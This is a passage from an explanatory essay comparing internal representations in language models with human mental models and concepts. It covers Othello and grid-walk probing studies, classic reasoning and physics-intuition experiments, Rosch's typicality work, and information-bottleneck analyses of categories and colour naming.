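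The trained network was more likely to make the same prediction for two different boards if both allowed the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks group states by what can happen next, rather than by the full state. In another experiment, they trained a network to write out the whole board. Even when it got some discs wrong, the board it produced often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

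These results may be compatible with the accurate board that researchers found inside Othello-GPT, though the two are hard to reconcile. The probe assigns a random label to each whole board, so a network that represents the 64 tiles separately will tend to give similar predictions for boards that differ by only a disc or two. This lowers its score even if its representation is accurate. The modest score on identical boards is harder to explain this way, because it means that the order of the moves influenced the answer. Grouping boards by legal moves does not rule out an accurate representation, since the random-walk taxi network also groups by legal moves and still has an accurate map.

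Training on Othello also helped with three more natural tasks, improving results on all of them for every type of network tested. In one task, transformers had to identify which player had more discs on the board. The transformer first trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training. So what these networks learn from the game carries over to some new questions about the board, even if they don't treat each position as a single state.

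### New meanings that go unused

The taxi, orbit and Othello networks had millions of examples to learn their worlds from. A chatbot often has to learn a new arrangement from a single prompt, without adjusting its weights. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use a structure they have just encountered.

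The researchers assigned common, unrelated words to the squares of a grid, so that "city" might be next to "wing". The prompt never described the grid. It contained only a long random walk across it, as a list of the words on the squares visited. Earlier work had found that a model's activations for the words gradually change to match the layout, so that words on neighbouring squares get similar vectors. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 series and one from the OLMo 2 series. One of their measures was

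$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{\sum_{i,j}\|h_i-h_j\|^2}$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A lower value means that neighbours on the grid are closer together in the activations.

The models reliably continued the walk with a word from a neighbouring square when the walk was part of their own reply, but often failed when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply. The two cases differed only by a few formatting tokens and the start of the answer, and the layout was equally clear in the activations in both. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a given context if it can be decoded but does not affect the model's response.

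Success in the easier situation isn't strong evidence that the models used the grid there either. A model can continue a walk by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying the word that came after it. The researchers set a harder task to rule out such shortcuts. After the walk, the prompt gave several pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two squares down, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Copying doesn't help here because words two squares apart never follow each other in the walk.

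With a two-step rule, the open models scored about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid and worse on most of the other layouts. When the rule was to move one square down, they also scored about 40% on that grid, but picking any neighbour seen in the walk would give 33%. Some of the models scored above 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so the rules themselves were not the main obstacle. The activations for the words matched the grid less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk, which suggests that the structure the models had built up while processing the walk was at least partly missing when they needed it.

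Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but all did badly on grids. With the coordinates in the prompt, the Gemini models got essentially everything right. When the researchers asked them only to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually, though not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. They could answer that question correctly without saying which word was on which square. Newer models may do better on grids, for example by writing out the layout step by step.

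## How human mental models work

Psychologists were asking whether people think with internal models decades before anyone looked for such models in neural networks. Most of their evidence is indirect, because they can rarely directly change what someone is thinking and see whether the answer changes. Instead, they rely on how long people take to answer and which mistakes they make.

### Craik's small-scale models

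In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) suggested that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions. It can use this model to try out several actions, pick the best one and prepare for future events. An engineer can reject a weak bridge design this way without building the bridge and sending a train across.

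One of Craik's examples is Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine from the 1870s. The height of the tide is roughly a sum of regular oscillations:

$$h(t) = \sum_i A_i \cos(\omega_i t + \phi_i)$$

Each term has its own size $A_i$, speed $\omega_i$ and starting point $\phi_i$, and comes from a cause such as the pull of the Moon. In the machine, a separate pulley moves up and down for each term, and a wire running over all the pulleys adds up their movements. The machine works like the sea in the respects that matter for the prediction, though it looks nothing like it. Craik called what the two have in common their relation-structure, which is close to what Shea calls structural correspondence. He also pointed out that any model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. There was little evidence in 1943 that brains work like this, and Craik presented the idea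 as a hypothesis.

### One layout or two

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird turned the idea into a theory of reasoning that makes testable predictions. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) explains that people build a separate model for each possibility that fits what they know. Each model has the same structure as the situation, as far as possible, so people can use it to find relations that nobody stated. To check a conclusion, they look for a model that fits the facts but not the conclusion. Working memory, which holds what we are thinking about at the moment, has little room, so problems that need several models should take longer and cause more errors.

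In *Reasoning by rule or model?*, Johnson-Laird (1988) tested this with descriptions of objects on a table. Suppose a jug is to the right of a cup and a plate is to the left of the cup. A knife is in front of the plate and a fork is in front of the jug. Only one layout fits:

$$\begin{array}{ccc}\text{plate} & \text{cup} & \text{jug}\\ \text{knife} & & \text{fork}\end{array}$$

The knife is to the left of the fork, although the description doesn't mention this. Now suppose the description places the plate to the left of the jug, without saying where it is in relation to the cup. Two layouts fit:

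$$\begin{array}{ccc}\text{plate} & \text{cup} & \text{jug}\\ \text{knife} & & \text{fork}\end{array} \qquad\qquad \begin{array}{ccc}\text{cup} & \text{plate} & \text{jug}\\ & \text{knife} & \text{fork}\end{array}$$

The knife is to the left of the fork in both layouts, so the answer is the same, but a person has to consider both to be sure. If the fork is in front of the cup instead, the two layouts lead to opposite answers, so no definite conclusion follows.

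Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne gave 18 adults four problems of each type. Schaeken, Breugelmans and Janssens (2014), in *Spatial Reasoning*, later gave the same types of problem to 48 psychology students in three groups. One group had no training. Another watched an instructor draw every possible layout for two simpler problems. The third group learned the rule that an object to the left of a second one is also to the left of anything on the second one's right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

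| Problem | Johnson-Laird | Schaeken and colleagues, no training | Taught to draw layouts | Taught the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layout | 70% | 90% | 94% | 88% |
| Two layouts, same answer | 46% | 58% | 83% | 48% |
| Two layouts, no definite answer | 8% | 54% | 77% | 75% |

A rival theory holds that people apply logical rules to the sentences. It predicts that the one-layout problem is harder than the two-layout problem with the same answer. This is because people have to work out that the plate is to the left of the jug in the one-layout problem, whereas the two-layout description states it. In both studies, the two-layout problem was harder.

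The number of layouts is a more likely cause of the difficulty than the useless sentence about the jug and the cup in the two-layout description, though that sentence could distract people. Johnson-Laird also describes a one-layout problem that contains a useless sentence and needs one fewer step of proof. People found it neither reliably easier nor reliably harder than the ordinary version. However, Schaeken and colleagues mention somewhat mixed results from other studies.

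Anyone who imagines only one of the two layouts will still get the right answer when both lead to it. The drop from 90% to 58% therefore probably comes from people who notice the ambiguity and then lose track, or conclude too quickly that nothing follows. Paper and pencil don't fully solve the problem. *Schoolchildren's Spatial Reasoning* reports that 348 children strongly preferred to consider a single arrangement even when others mattered, and that working memory limits couldn't fully explain this.

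The theory also predicts some errors that are hard to see coming. Suppose that exactly one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

- It contains a king or an ace, or both.
- It contains a queen or an ace, or both.
- It contains a jack or a ten, or both.

In one experiment, people were told that only one of three statements about a hand of cards was true, and were asked whether the hand could contain an ace. Although 95% said yes, the answer is no, because an ace would make two of the statements true. According to Johnson-Laird, people imagine how each statement could be true but leave out that the other two must then be false. People answered 15% of a set of such problems correctly, compared with 91% of similar problems where this shortcut doesn't lead to a wrong answer. A computer program based on the theory had predicted the errors, which is better evidence for the theory than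 explaining them afterwards would have been.

### Pulleys, one link at a time

A mental model of objects on a table lasts about as long as someone is working on the problem. *Mental Models*, a 1983 collection edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens, is about the longer-lasting kind, knowledge of how something works. One chapter compared people who think of electric current as flowing water with people who think of it as a moving crowd. Those who pictured water did better on questions about batteries, and those who pictured a crowd did better on questions about resistors. Such beliefs can last for years, and people can use them to build a temporary model of a particular circuit.

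In Mary Hegarty's 1992 experiments, people built a temporary mental model from a diagram of pulleys. Researchers have since given language models the same kind of test. Participants saw a rope running over and under several pulleys and judged statements about what happens when someone pulls the free end, such as "The upper left pulley turns counterclockwise." The parts of a real pulley system all move at once, so if people imagined the whole system moving, they should take about the same time to judge each part.

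Hegarty and Sims (1994), in *Individual differences in mental animation during mechanical reasoning*, repeated the test with 33 students. For one of the pulley systems, judging the movement of a part near the pulled end of the rope took 7.1 seconds, a part in the middle took 8.7 and a part at the far end took 11.1. Judging statements about what was attached to what took about 5 seconds wherever the part was. Eye-tracking showed that people looked at the part in question and the parts before it, but seldom at later ones. They seem to follow the rope from the pulled end and work out each movement from the one before. Blackwell, Jansen and Marriott (2000), in *Restricted Focus Viewer*, found similar results when participants saw a blurred diagram and had to move a small, sharp window over it.

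Students with low scores on a test of imagining folded paper were wrong about the nearest parts 2% of the time and about the farthest parts 42% of the time. High scorers made few errors anywhere. *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*, also by Hegarty, describes a computer program that reproduces this pattern. The program got stuck partway through a system of two pulleys when its working memory could hold only three items. It reached the end when it had room for four, or when it had room for three but discarded parts it no longer needed. People can free up memory by drawing arrows on the diagram, and low scorers who did so made fewer errors.

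People who work along the rope could be imagining the motion or applying a verbal rule at each pulley, as Hegarty's program does. Experiments by Daniel Schwartz and colleagues, which Hegarty (2004) reviews in *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation*, are better evidence that people imagine motion. In one experiment, people judged whether a knob on one gear would fit into a groove on another once the gears had turned. The time they took increased in proportion to the angle the gears had to turn.

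In another experiment, people compared a wide glass and a thin glass with water at the same level. They were poor at saying which would pour first if both were tilted. But when they closed their eyes and tilted a glass until the imagined water would pour, they were almost always right. They could not do this lying down with the glass held sideways, so the simulation evidently depends on gravity as well as the glass's appearance.

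### Maps in the head

The psychologist Edward Tolman argued in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948) that even rats learn a layout rather than a series of turns. In one experiment, rats learned to reach food by a winding alley. The researchers then blocked the alley and offered 18 straight paths fanning out from the start. The most popular path, chosen by 36% of the rats, led almost directly to where the food had been. However, a lamp near the food may have guided them, which weakens the evidence that they had learned the layout.

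An earlier experiment by Tolman and Charles Honzik avoids this problem. Rats wandered through a maze with no food in it for ten days. On the eleventh day the researchers put food at the end. The next day these rats made about as few errors as rats that had found food there all along, because they had already learned their way around.

Later work found a possible mechanism. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported the place cells described earlier. In 2005, Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group described grid cells, each of which fires at many places arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. This pattern could help an animal keep track of distance and direction. In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded place cells in rats that were about to return to a remembered source of food. Before a rat set off, its cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced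 the path it was about to take. This looks much like the trying out of actions that Craik described, although recordings alone can't show that the rat used the sequence to choose its path.

People also build mental maps from descriptions, and Tversky (1991) notes that they can correct these maps when they get lost. But the maps don't have to be accurate to be useful. In 1978, Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people for the direction from San Diego to Reno. Most said northeast, although Reno is to the northwest. California is mostly west of Nevada, and people seem to have applied this to the two cities. Stevens and Coupe produced the same kind of error with invented maps by changing where the borders ran, so poor schooling in geography can't be the whole explanation.

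People's mental maps may not fit on a flat surface. In 2017, William Warren and colleagues had people explore a virtual maze with two "wormholes", which moved them to another part of the maze and turned them by 90 degrees without a visible break. People learned to use the wormholes as shortcuts and didn't notice that the space was impossible. The researchers concluded that people store a network of places joined by paths, with rough distances and angles. Vafa and colleagues argued that impossible streets show that a neural network trained on taxi routes has no coherent map. By that standard, the people in the maze had no coherent map either, although they could find their way.

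### Falling balls and block towers

Around 1980, Michael McCloskey and colleagues showed students a drawing of a curved tube lying flat and asked them to draw the path of a ball shot out of it. The ball travels in a straight line once it leaves the tube, but many students drew a path that kept curving. In another test, students tried to drop a ball onto a target while walking. About half let go when the ball was directly above the target, as though it would fall straight down, but the ball keeps moving forward as it falls. McCloskey compared these beliefs to the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out.

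People often do better when they can see the motion. Hegarty notes that some people who draw the wrong path for the curved tube can pick out the right one in an animation. Kaiser (1992) found that animation helps only when a single property of the motion matters.

Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2013 that people predict everyday physical events with a rough simulation, similar to the physics program in a video game. Participants looked at 60 towers of blocks and judged whether each would fall. The model starts from the positions of the blocks, $s$, adds a small random error, $\varepsilon_i$, and simulates what happens next. It does this $k$ times and averages the share of blocks that fall:

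$$\text{judgment} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{fallen}(s + \varepsilon_i)$$

The model's answers correlated with people's judgments at 0.92. Without the random errors, the correlation was only 0.64. The errors explain why a tower in delicate but perfect balance looks to people as if it will fall, because they shift the blocks slightly, which brings the tower down in most of the simulated runs.

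Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected that researchers had selected tasks on which simulation models do well. Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, including Davis, found a more specific problem in a 2020 study. People watched the start of a physical event and judged how likely various outcomes were. They consistently rated two things happening together as more likely than one of them happening. Averaging simulated runs can't produce this error, because the runs in which both things happen can't outnumber the runs in which one does. Random variation could reverse an occasional pair of judgments, but not most of them. Johnson-Laird describes the same error in judgments about explanations, where people rate a cause and its effect together as more likely than either alone. People may therefore simulate a falling tower but still answer some questions according to how good a story the answer makes.

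### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how complete their mental models are. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked 16 graduate students at Yale to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as a zipper, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after they answered questions about crucial details. In later experiments, ratings fell much less for facts, such as capital cities, and hardly at all for the plots of films or for procedures such as baking cookies.

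Rozenblit and Keil think that people mistake what they can work out with a device in front of them for what they already know. This seems plausible. Someone who has taken the lid off a toilet can see the float rise and the valve close, so they need to remember very little. A sketchy model is then good enough for most purposes, and its gaps show up only when somebody asks for an explanation.

### Rules and associations

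Some psychologists don't accept that people reason mainly with models. Martin Braine and Lance Rips argued that the mind contains rules of inference like those of formal logic. On this view, people reduce an argument to its logical form and then apply the rules, so arguments that need more steps should be harder. Some experiments support this prediction. The spatial problems count against one set of rules, but Johnson-Laird concedes that another set might fit the results. Other psychologists think that people weigh probabilities instead of testing whether a conclusion must be true, a view that Johnson-Laird (2015) disputes.

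Simple associations can also produce answers that look like reasoning. Johnson-Laird (1999) describes Peter Wason's test with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, B, 2 and 3, and the rule is that a card with an A has a 2 on the back. Most people turn over the A alone, or the A and the 2. They should turn over the A and the 3, because an A behind the 3 would break the rule. Jonathan Evans later changed the rule to say that a card with an A does *not* have a 2 on the back. Most people still picked the A and the 2, which was now correct. They seem to have picked the cards the rule mentions, without imagining what could be on the back.

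Johnson-Laird's best evidence that people don't reason by association alone comes from their written explanations of why a conclusion doesn't follow. When the conclusion was possible but not certain, people gave a counterexample 51% of the time, and those who used counterexamples tended to be more accurate. Association alone can't easily explain this, though about half of the explanations used other methods.

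The evidence favours a mixture of methods, at least when people reason about machines. *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning* (Munoz Rubke, 2025) describes mechanical reasoning as a combination of simulation with beliefs and rules of thumb, such as that two pulleys joined by an uncrossed belt turn the same way. People can also switch between methods within a few minutes. Schwartz and a colleague asked people about rows of interlocking gears. At first, people imagined each gear turning, often moving their hands as they did so. After a few problems they noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions, and from then on they used that rule.

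## How models and people group things into concepts

A person has to recognise each disc as a gear, whatever it is made of, before applying the rule about neighbouring gears. Psychologists have been collecting data since the 1970s on how people group things into concepts, and researchers have begun to compare those data with the vectors inside language models.

### Robins and penguins

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people consider some members of a category much better examples of it than others. When she asked people to rate members of categories, they rated a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and an orange as a better example of a fruit than a squash. Psychologists call this typicality. Her findings contradicted an older view that treats each concept as a definition, so that anything with certain features is a bird and all birds are equally birds.

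Rosch proposed that people organise a category around a prototype, or typical member, and compare other things with it. In exemplar theory, a rival account, people store many individual examples and compare new things with those. Both theories predict that people will judge a penguin to be a poor example of a bird.

An atypical member of a category can still clearly belong to it. Hardly anyone doubts that a penguin is a bird. But membership can also be a matter of degree, as Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg showed in 1978. For instance, a dress is clearly clothing, but a sticking plaster is a doubtful case.

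If people kept only the label "bird" for each animal, they couldn't call one bird a better example than another. Typicality is therefore a useful test of how much detail remains about the members of a category.

### What a grouping costs

In rate-distortion theory, which came up earlier with JPEG images, the best simplified version $\hat{X}$ of an original $X$ is the one that minimises

$$I(X;\hat{X}) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})]$$

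The first term is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that either variable gives about the other. The second is the average distortion, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it is weighted.

Take eight equally likely animals, four birds and four fish. Picking out one of eight takes 3 bits. Once you know that the animal is a bird, four possibilities are left, and picking out one of those takes 2 bits. The label has therefore told you 1 bit. For any set of groups $C$ with sizes $|C_c|$, the calculation is

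$$I(X;C) = \log_2 |X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c |C_c| \log_2 |C_c| = 3 - \frac{4\cdot 2 + 4\cdot 2}{8} = 1$$

Putting all eight animals in one group would lower this to 0 bits, and giving each its own group would raise it to 3.

Somebody has to decide what counts as distortion. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, replaces distortion with information about something we care about, $Y$:

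$$\min\; I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

Here $Z$ is the simplified version and $\beta$ sets the weight given to information about $Y$. How efficient a grouping is depends on which information it is meant to preserve. If $Y$ is whether an animal can fly, a good grouping separates the robin from the penguin, but if $Y$ is whether it hunts in the sea, a good grouping puts the penguin with the cod.

### Forty models and 1,049 items

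*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used these ideas to compare people with more than 40 language models. The researchers digitised Rosch's data from 1973 and 1975 and McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models had between 300 million and 72 billion weights. Most were decoders such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which predict the next token. A few were encoders such as BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. The researchers also included Word2Vec and GloVe, which predate transformers and give each word one fixed vector.

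For each item, the researchers took the vector from the model's embedding table and the vectors from every layer as the model processed a sentence like "This is a robin." They then sorted the vectors with k-means, using as many groups as there were human categories. K-means puts each vector in the group with the nearest average, recomputes the averages and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researchers measured agreement between these groups and the human categories with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for identical groupings.

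Every model matched the human categories better than chance, but only moderately, with average scores of about 0.45 for the embedding tables and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large scored 0.60 with only 340 million weights, equalling or beating models 100 times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe came close to the best scores of current models. Knowing which words tend to occur together is evidently enough to recover a good part of the human categories.

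The size of the agreement is less certain than these averages suggest. An appendix table gives far lower scores for the embedding tables of individual models, between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT-large and under 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B. The appendix table also has negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so something in it is wrong.

Shani and colleagues also translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. In those languages, larger models matched the human categories better, while in English size made no clear difference. Shani and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen too little text in the other languages. They also studied OLMo-7B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training. Its agreement with the human categories rose quickly at first and then slowly, while the layer that agreed best moved from near the end of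 the network towards the middle.

The match on typicality was much worse. The researchers correlated people's ratings with a measure of how close each item's vector lay to its category. These are some of the results for the embedding tables:

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
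| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Most of the other models also scored below 0.2. CLIP, an OpenAI model, scored higher, possibly because it was trained to match captions with pictures, but its scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.15 at its best layer for categories. The paper describes the closeness measure both as similarity to the vector for the category's name and as similarity to the centre of the group. These could give different results, because the vector for the word "bird" may not lie at the centre of the bird group.

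Finally, Shani and colleagues scored each grouping with a formula that adds its complexity to its distortion:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\|e_i - \bar{e}_c\|^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector for item $i$ and $\bar{e}_c$ is the average vector of its group. A lower score counts as more efficient. Groups formed from the models' vectors scored lower than the human categories in all three datasets. The researchers concluded that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because they preserve meaning.

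### Human categories in a model's space

The human data consist of categories and ratings and contain no vectors, so the researchers could compute the distortion of the human categories only from a model's vectors. K-means searches for the grouping of those vectors that minimizes this same measure.

In an invented example, a model places our eight animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the eagle at 2, the penguin at 7, and the four fish at 8, 9, 10 and 11. People group the penguin with the birds, which gives an average squared distance of 4.25, a complexity of 1 bit and a total score of 5.25. K-means groups it with the fish, which lowers the distance to 1.5, the complexity to 0.95 bits and the total to 2.45. By this formula, the model's grouping is more than twice as efficient as the human one, but only because the model placed the penguin oddly close to the fish and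 k-means grouped the animals by position.

The complexity term probably also puts the human categories at a disadvantage. For a given number of groups, complexity is highest when the groups are equally large, and psychologists tend to choose similar numbers of items for each category. Rosch's 1975 data have 552 items in ten categories. If the categories were exactly equal in size, their complexity would be $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten groups. K-means can produce groups of unequal size, which have lower complexity.

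So the human categories were almost certain to score worse, and the result is weak evidence that people compress less than models do. A fairer test would also score both groupings in a space built from human judgments of similarity. Such spaces exist for pictures of everyday objects, and the models' groups would probably score as inefficient in them.

Another problem with saying that the models compress is that the model gives every item its own vector, and the researchers' k-means program groups the items afterwards. Any information in the vectors that distinguishes a robin from a penguin is still available to later layers.

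The low typicality scores are a better reason to think that models and people differ, but the method may have lowered them. The words appeared alone or in a bare sentence, where "bat" could mean the animal or the baseball bat. Shani and colleagues counted dictionary senses and found that such ambiguity was uncommon in their items, with a median of two senses. Many items also consist of several tokens, about 2.2 on average for Llama. The embedding table has no entry for the whole word in these cases, so the researchers had to average the entries for its pieces, which may contain little information about the animal or tool the word stands for. They report that the number of tokens didn't correlate with their results. Still, having one vector for each whole word may have helped Word2Vec do so well.

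The study needed access to the models' vectors, so it excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. We don't know whether larger and newer models would match the typicality ratings better.

The efficiency score doesn't seem to predict how capable a model is either. Among 13 models trained to follow instructions, its correlation with scores on the MMLU exam was −0.20. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about half the time. Gemma 2 9B had the best exam score and the least efficient groups.

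### Colour words

People look far more efficient when the measure is based on human perception. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) studied how speakers of different languages name colours. Their main data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. They added data from American English.

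In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour. The speaker's meaning is a small cloud of similar colours around one chip. The researchers placed the chips in a standard colour space in which distances roughly match how different colours look to people, and set the width of the cloud from data on how well people can tell colours apart. On hearing "blue", the listener imagines all the colours that the speaker might have called blue, weighted by how likely each one is. The information bottleneck then becomes

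$$\min\; I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;Y)$$

where $M$ is the speaker's meaning, $W$ is the word and $Y$ is the colour in the world. A language with one word for every chip would be perfectly precise but very complex. A language with a single colour word would cost nothing and say nothing. For each value of $\beta$ a computer can find the best possible naming system, and these systems form a curve that no language can beat.

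All the languages lay close to the curve. Their average deviation from the optimum was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measures complexity by the number of colour words. The category boundaries in the artificial systems also resembled those in the real ones. As $\beta$ rises above 1, the artificial systems' categories split at certain points, and $\beta$ alone accounted for much of the difference between languages with few colour words and those with many.

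The model also depends on how often people want to talk about each colour, which the researchers estimated from the naming data itself. That could make the languages look better than they are, so the researchers estimated these frequencies from some of the languages and tested the model on others. The fit was still good.

*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) later applied the same approach to household containers and animals, which are much closer to Rosch's categories. So human concepts don't seem to be generally wasteful. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured human categories by how well they preserve what people perceive, and found them nearly optimal. Shani and colleagues' finding that they are inefficient can also be true, because it is based on how well the categories fit a language model's vectors.

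However, efficient categories aren't always human-like. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) describes a 2021 experiment in which two neural networks communicated about colours. They developed very efficient naming systems, but some of the categories differed from human ones. In a similar experiment a year later, the naming systems were both efficient and human-like.

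Language models can show the same tendency. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky gave models random colour-naming systems and had them relearn the systems over repeated rounds, using only examples in the prompt. The systems became more efficient, as they do in experiments with people. But only Google's Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of trade-offs found in human languages. Other leading models settled on simple systems that made few distinctions. This is stronger evidence that models over-compress than the k-means comparison is, because the measure doesn't depend on the models' vectors. However, it covers only one domain and one way of prompting, and Gemini's result suggests that the tendency isn't inherent to language models.

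For a language model, the natural choice of $Y$ is the text that comes next. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* reports that, with this choice, training brings models close to the information bottleneck limit. They keep information that helps with prediction and lose much of the rest. Details about a penguin that matter to people but rarely affect what they write would then be among the first lost.

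### Concepts from descriptions

Researchers can avoid the problem of isolated words by giving the model a description and having it predict the word. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite", which should lead to "moon". They put example descriptions, paired with the right words, before each prompt, then took the vector from which the model predicted its answer. LLaMA3-70B gave the expected word 80% of the time with one example and 89% with 24.

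When the only example paired the same description with a meaningless label, the model repeated the label. As the researchers added correct examples for other things, it increasingly gave the right word instead, so it wasn't simply copying from the prompt. The pattern of similarities among the vectors also became more stable. Its correlation with the pattern for 120 examples was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24.

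Xu and colleagues then used the vectors to predict human judgments and compared them with vectors from FastText, which, like Word2Vec, gives each word a fixed vector.

| Human data | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings for pairs of words (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Odd one out of three objects (accuracy) | 52% | 43% |
| Category of an object (accuracy) | 91% | 78% |

In the second test, people saw three pictures and picked the one that didn't belong. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and because people disagree, no method could get more than about 68%. The model's vectors scored a little over halfway between guessing and that ceiling, and did worst where people had chosen by colour or texture. The third test was easier than the k-means test because the categories were given, and the method only had to find the one whose members were most similar to the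 object. Comparing an object with a category's average worked about as well as comparing it with stored examples, so this test doesn't favour Rosch's theory over its rival.

The vectors also captured differences within categories. People had rated items on 52 combinations of category and feature, such as the speed or size of animals and the age of clothing. The median correlation between the model's predictions and these ratings was 0.82, and the predictions were worst for the age of clothing.

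Shani and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model, and at its best layer for categories, its correlations with typicality ranged from −0.11 to 0.05. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because speed and typicality differ. But a vector that predicts how people rank animals by speed and size clearly contains a good deal of information about how animals differ. The model therefore seems likely to have much of the detail that didn't show up when it was given isolated words.

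Brain data support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Xu and colleagues used brain scans of three people looking at pictures of the objects. They fitted a linear formula to predict the activity at each point in the brain from the model's vector for the object. The predictions worked across large parts of the visual system and were best in areas that respond to particular kinds of things, such as faces, bodies and places. In the early visual areas, which process simpler properties of the image, vectors based on human similarity judgments explained more of the activity than the model's vectors did.

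Like a probe, such a formula shows only that the model's vectors contain information related to brain activity. A brain and a network could share that information and still organise it quite differently. Xu and colleagues also note that a model doesn't necessarily use these vectors when it writes ordinary text.

Changde Du and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can produce human-like similarity judgments. They collected millions of odd-one-out choices from a language model and from a model that also takes images, and worked out from these which properties the choices depended on. Most of these properties made sense to people, and the models' groupings resembled human ones.

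The weakness on colour and texture fits the results of a 2025 study by Qihui Xu and colleagues, which compared models' ratings of several thousand words with people's. The ratings matched best for properties that don't involve the senses, such as how emotional a word is, less well for sensory properties, and worst for those involving movement, such as how much people use their hands with a thing. Models trained on images as well as text matched people better on visual properties. Training on text alone therefore seems to leave gaps in what models learn about the senses and movement, whether or not words can have meaning without experience.

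### Do different networks arrive at the same concepts?

Xu and colleagues also compared models with each other. Models that were good at finding words from descriptions had similar patterns of similarity among their vectors, while the weaker ones differed from the rest in various ways. The closer a model's pattern was to that of LLaMA3-70B, the better the model did on other tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. Larger models tended to have patterns closer to LLaMA3-70B's, so size may explain part of this. An earlier paper, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization*, found that bigger and better models organise concepts more like WikiData, a large public database of facts.

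In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on the same statistical model of reality. This would happen even if one network were trained only on text and another only on images. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this comparison, text and images are like shadows of the same world.

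Their main evidence came from pictures with captions. Take a photograph of a car. A vision model finds the ten other photographs whose vectors are most similar, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to the car's caption. If two of the pictures on the first list belong to captions on the second, the score for that photograph is 0.2. In general it is

$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}^{a}_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^{b}_k(i)|}{k}$$

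where $\mathcal{N}^{a}_k(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}^{b}_k(i)$ are the two lists of $k$ neighbours. Huh and colleagues averaged this over 1,024 pairs and found that better language models agreed more with vision models.

With only 1,024 pictures in the set, two models can pick the same neighbours because there are no closer matches. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 in the original set, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, to 0.008 with 15 million pictures. The vision model could now find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model found captions about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept agreeing as the set grew, so the measure itself didn't cause the drop.

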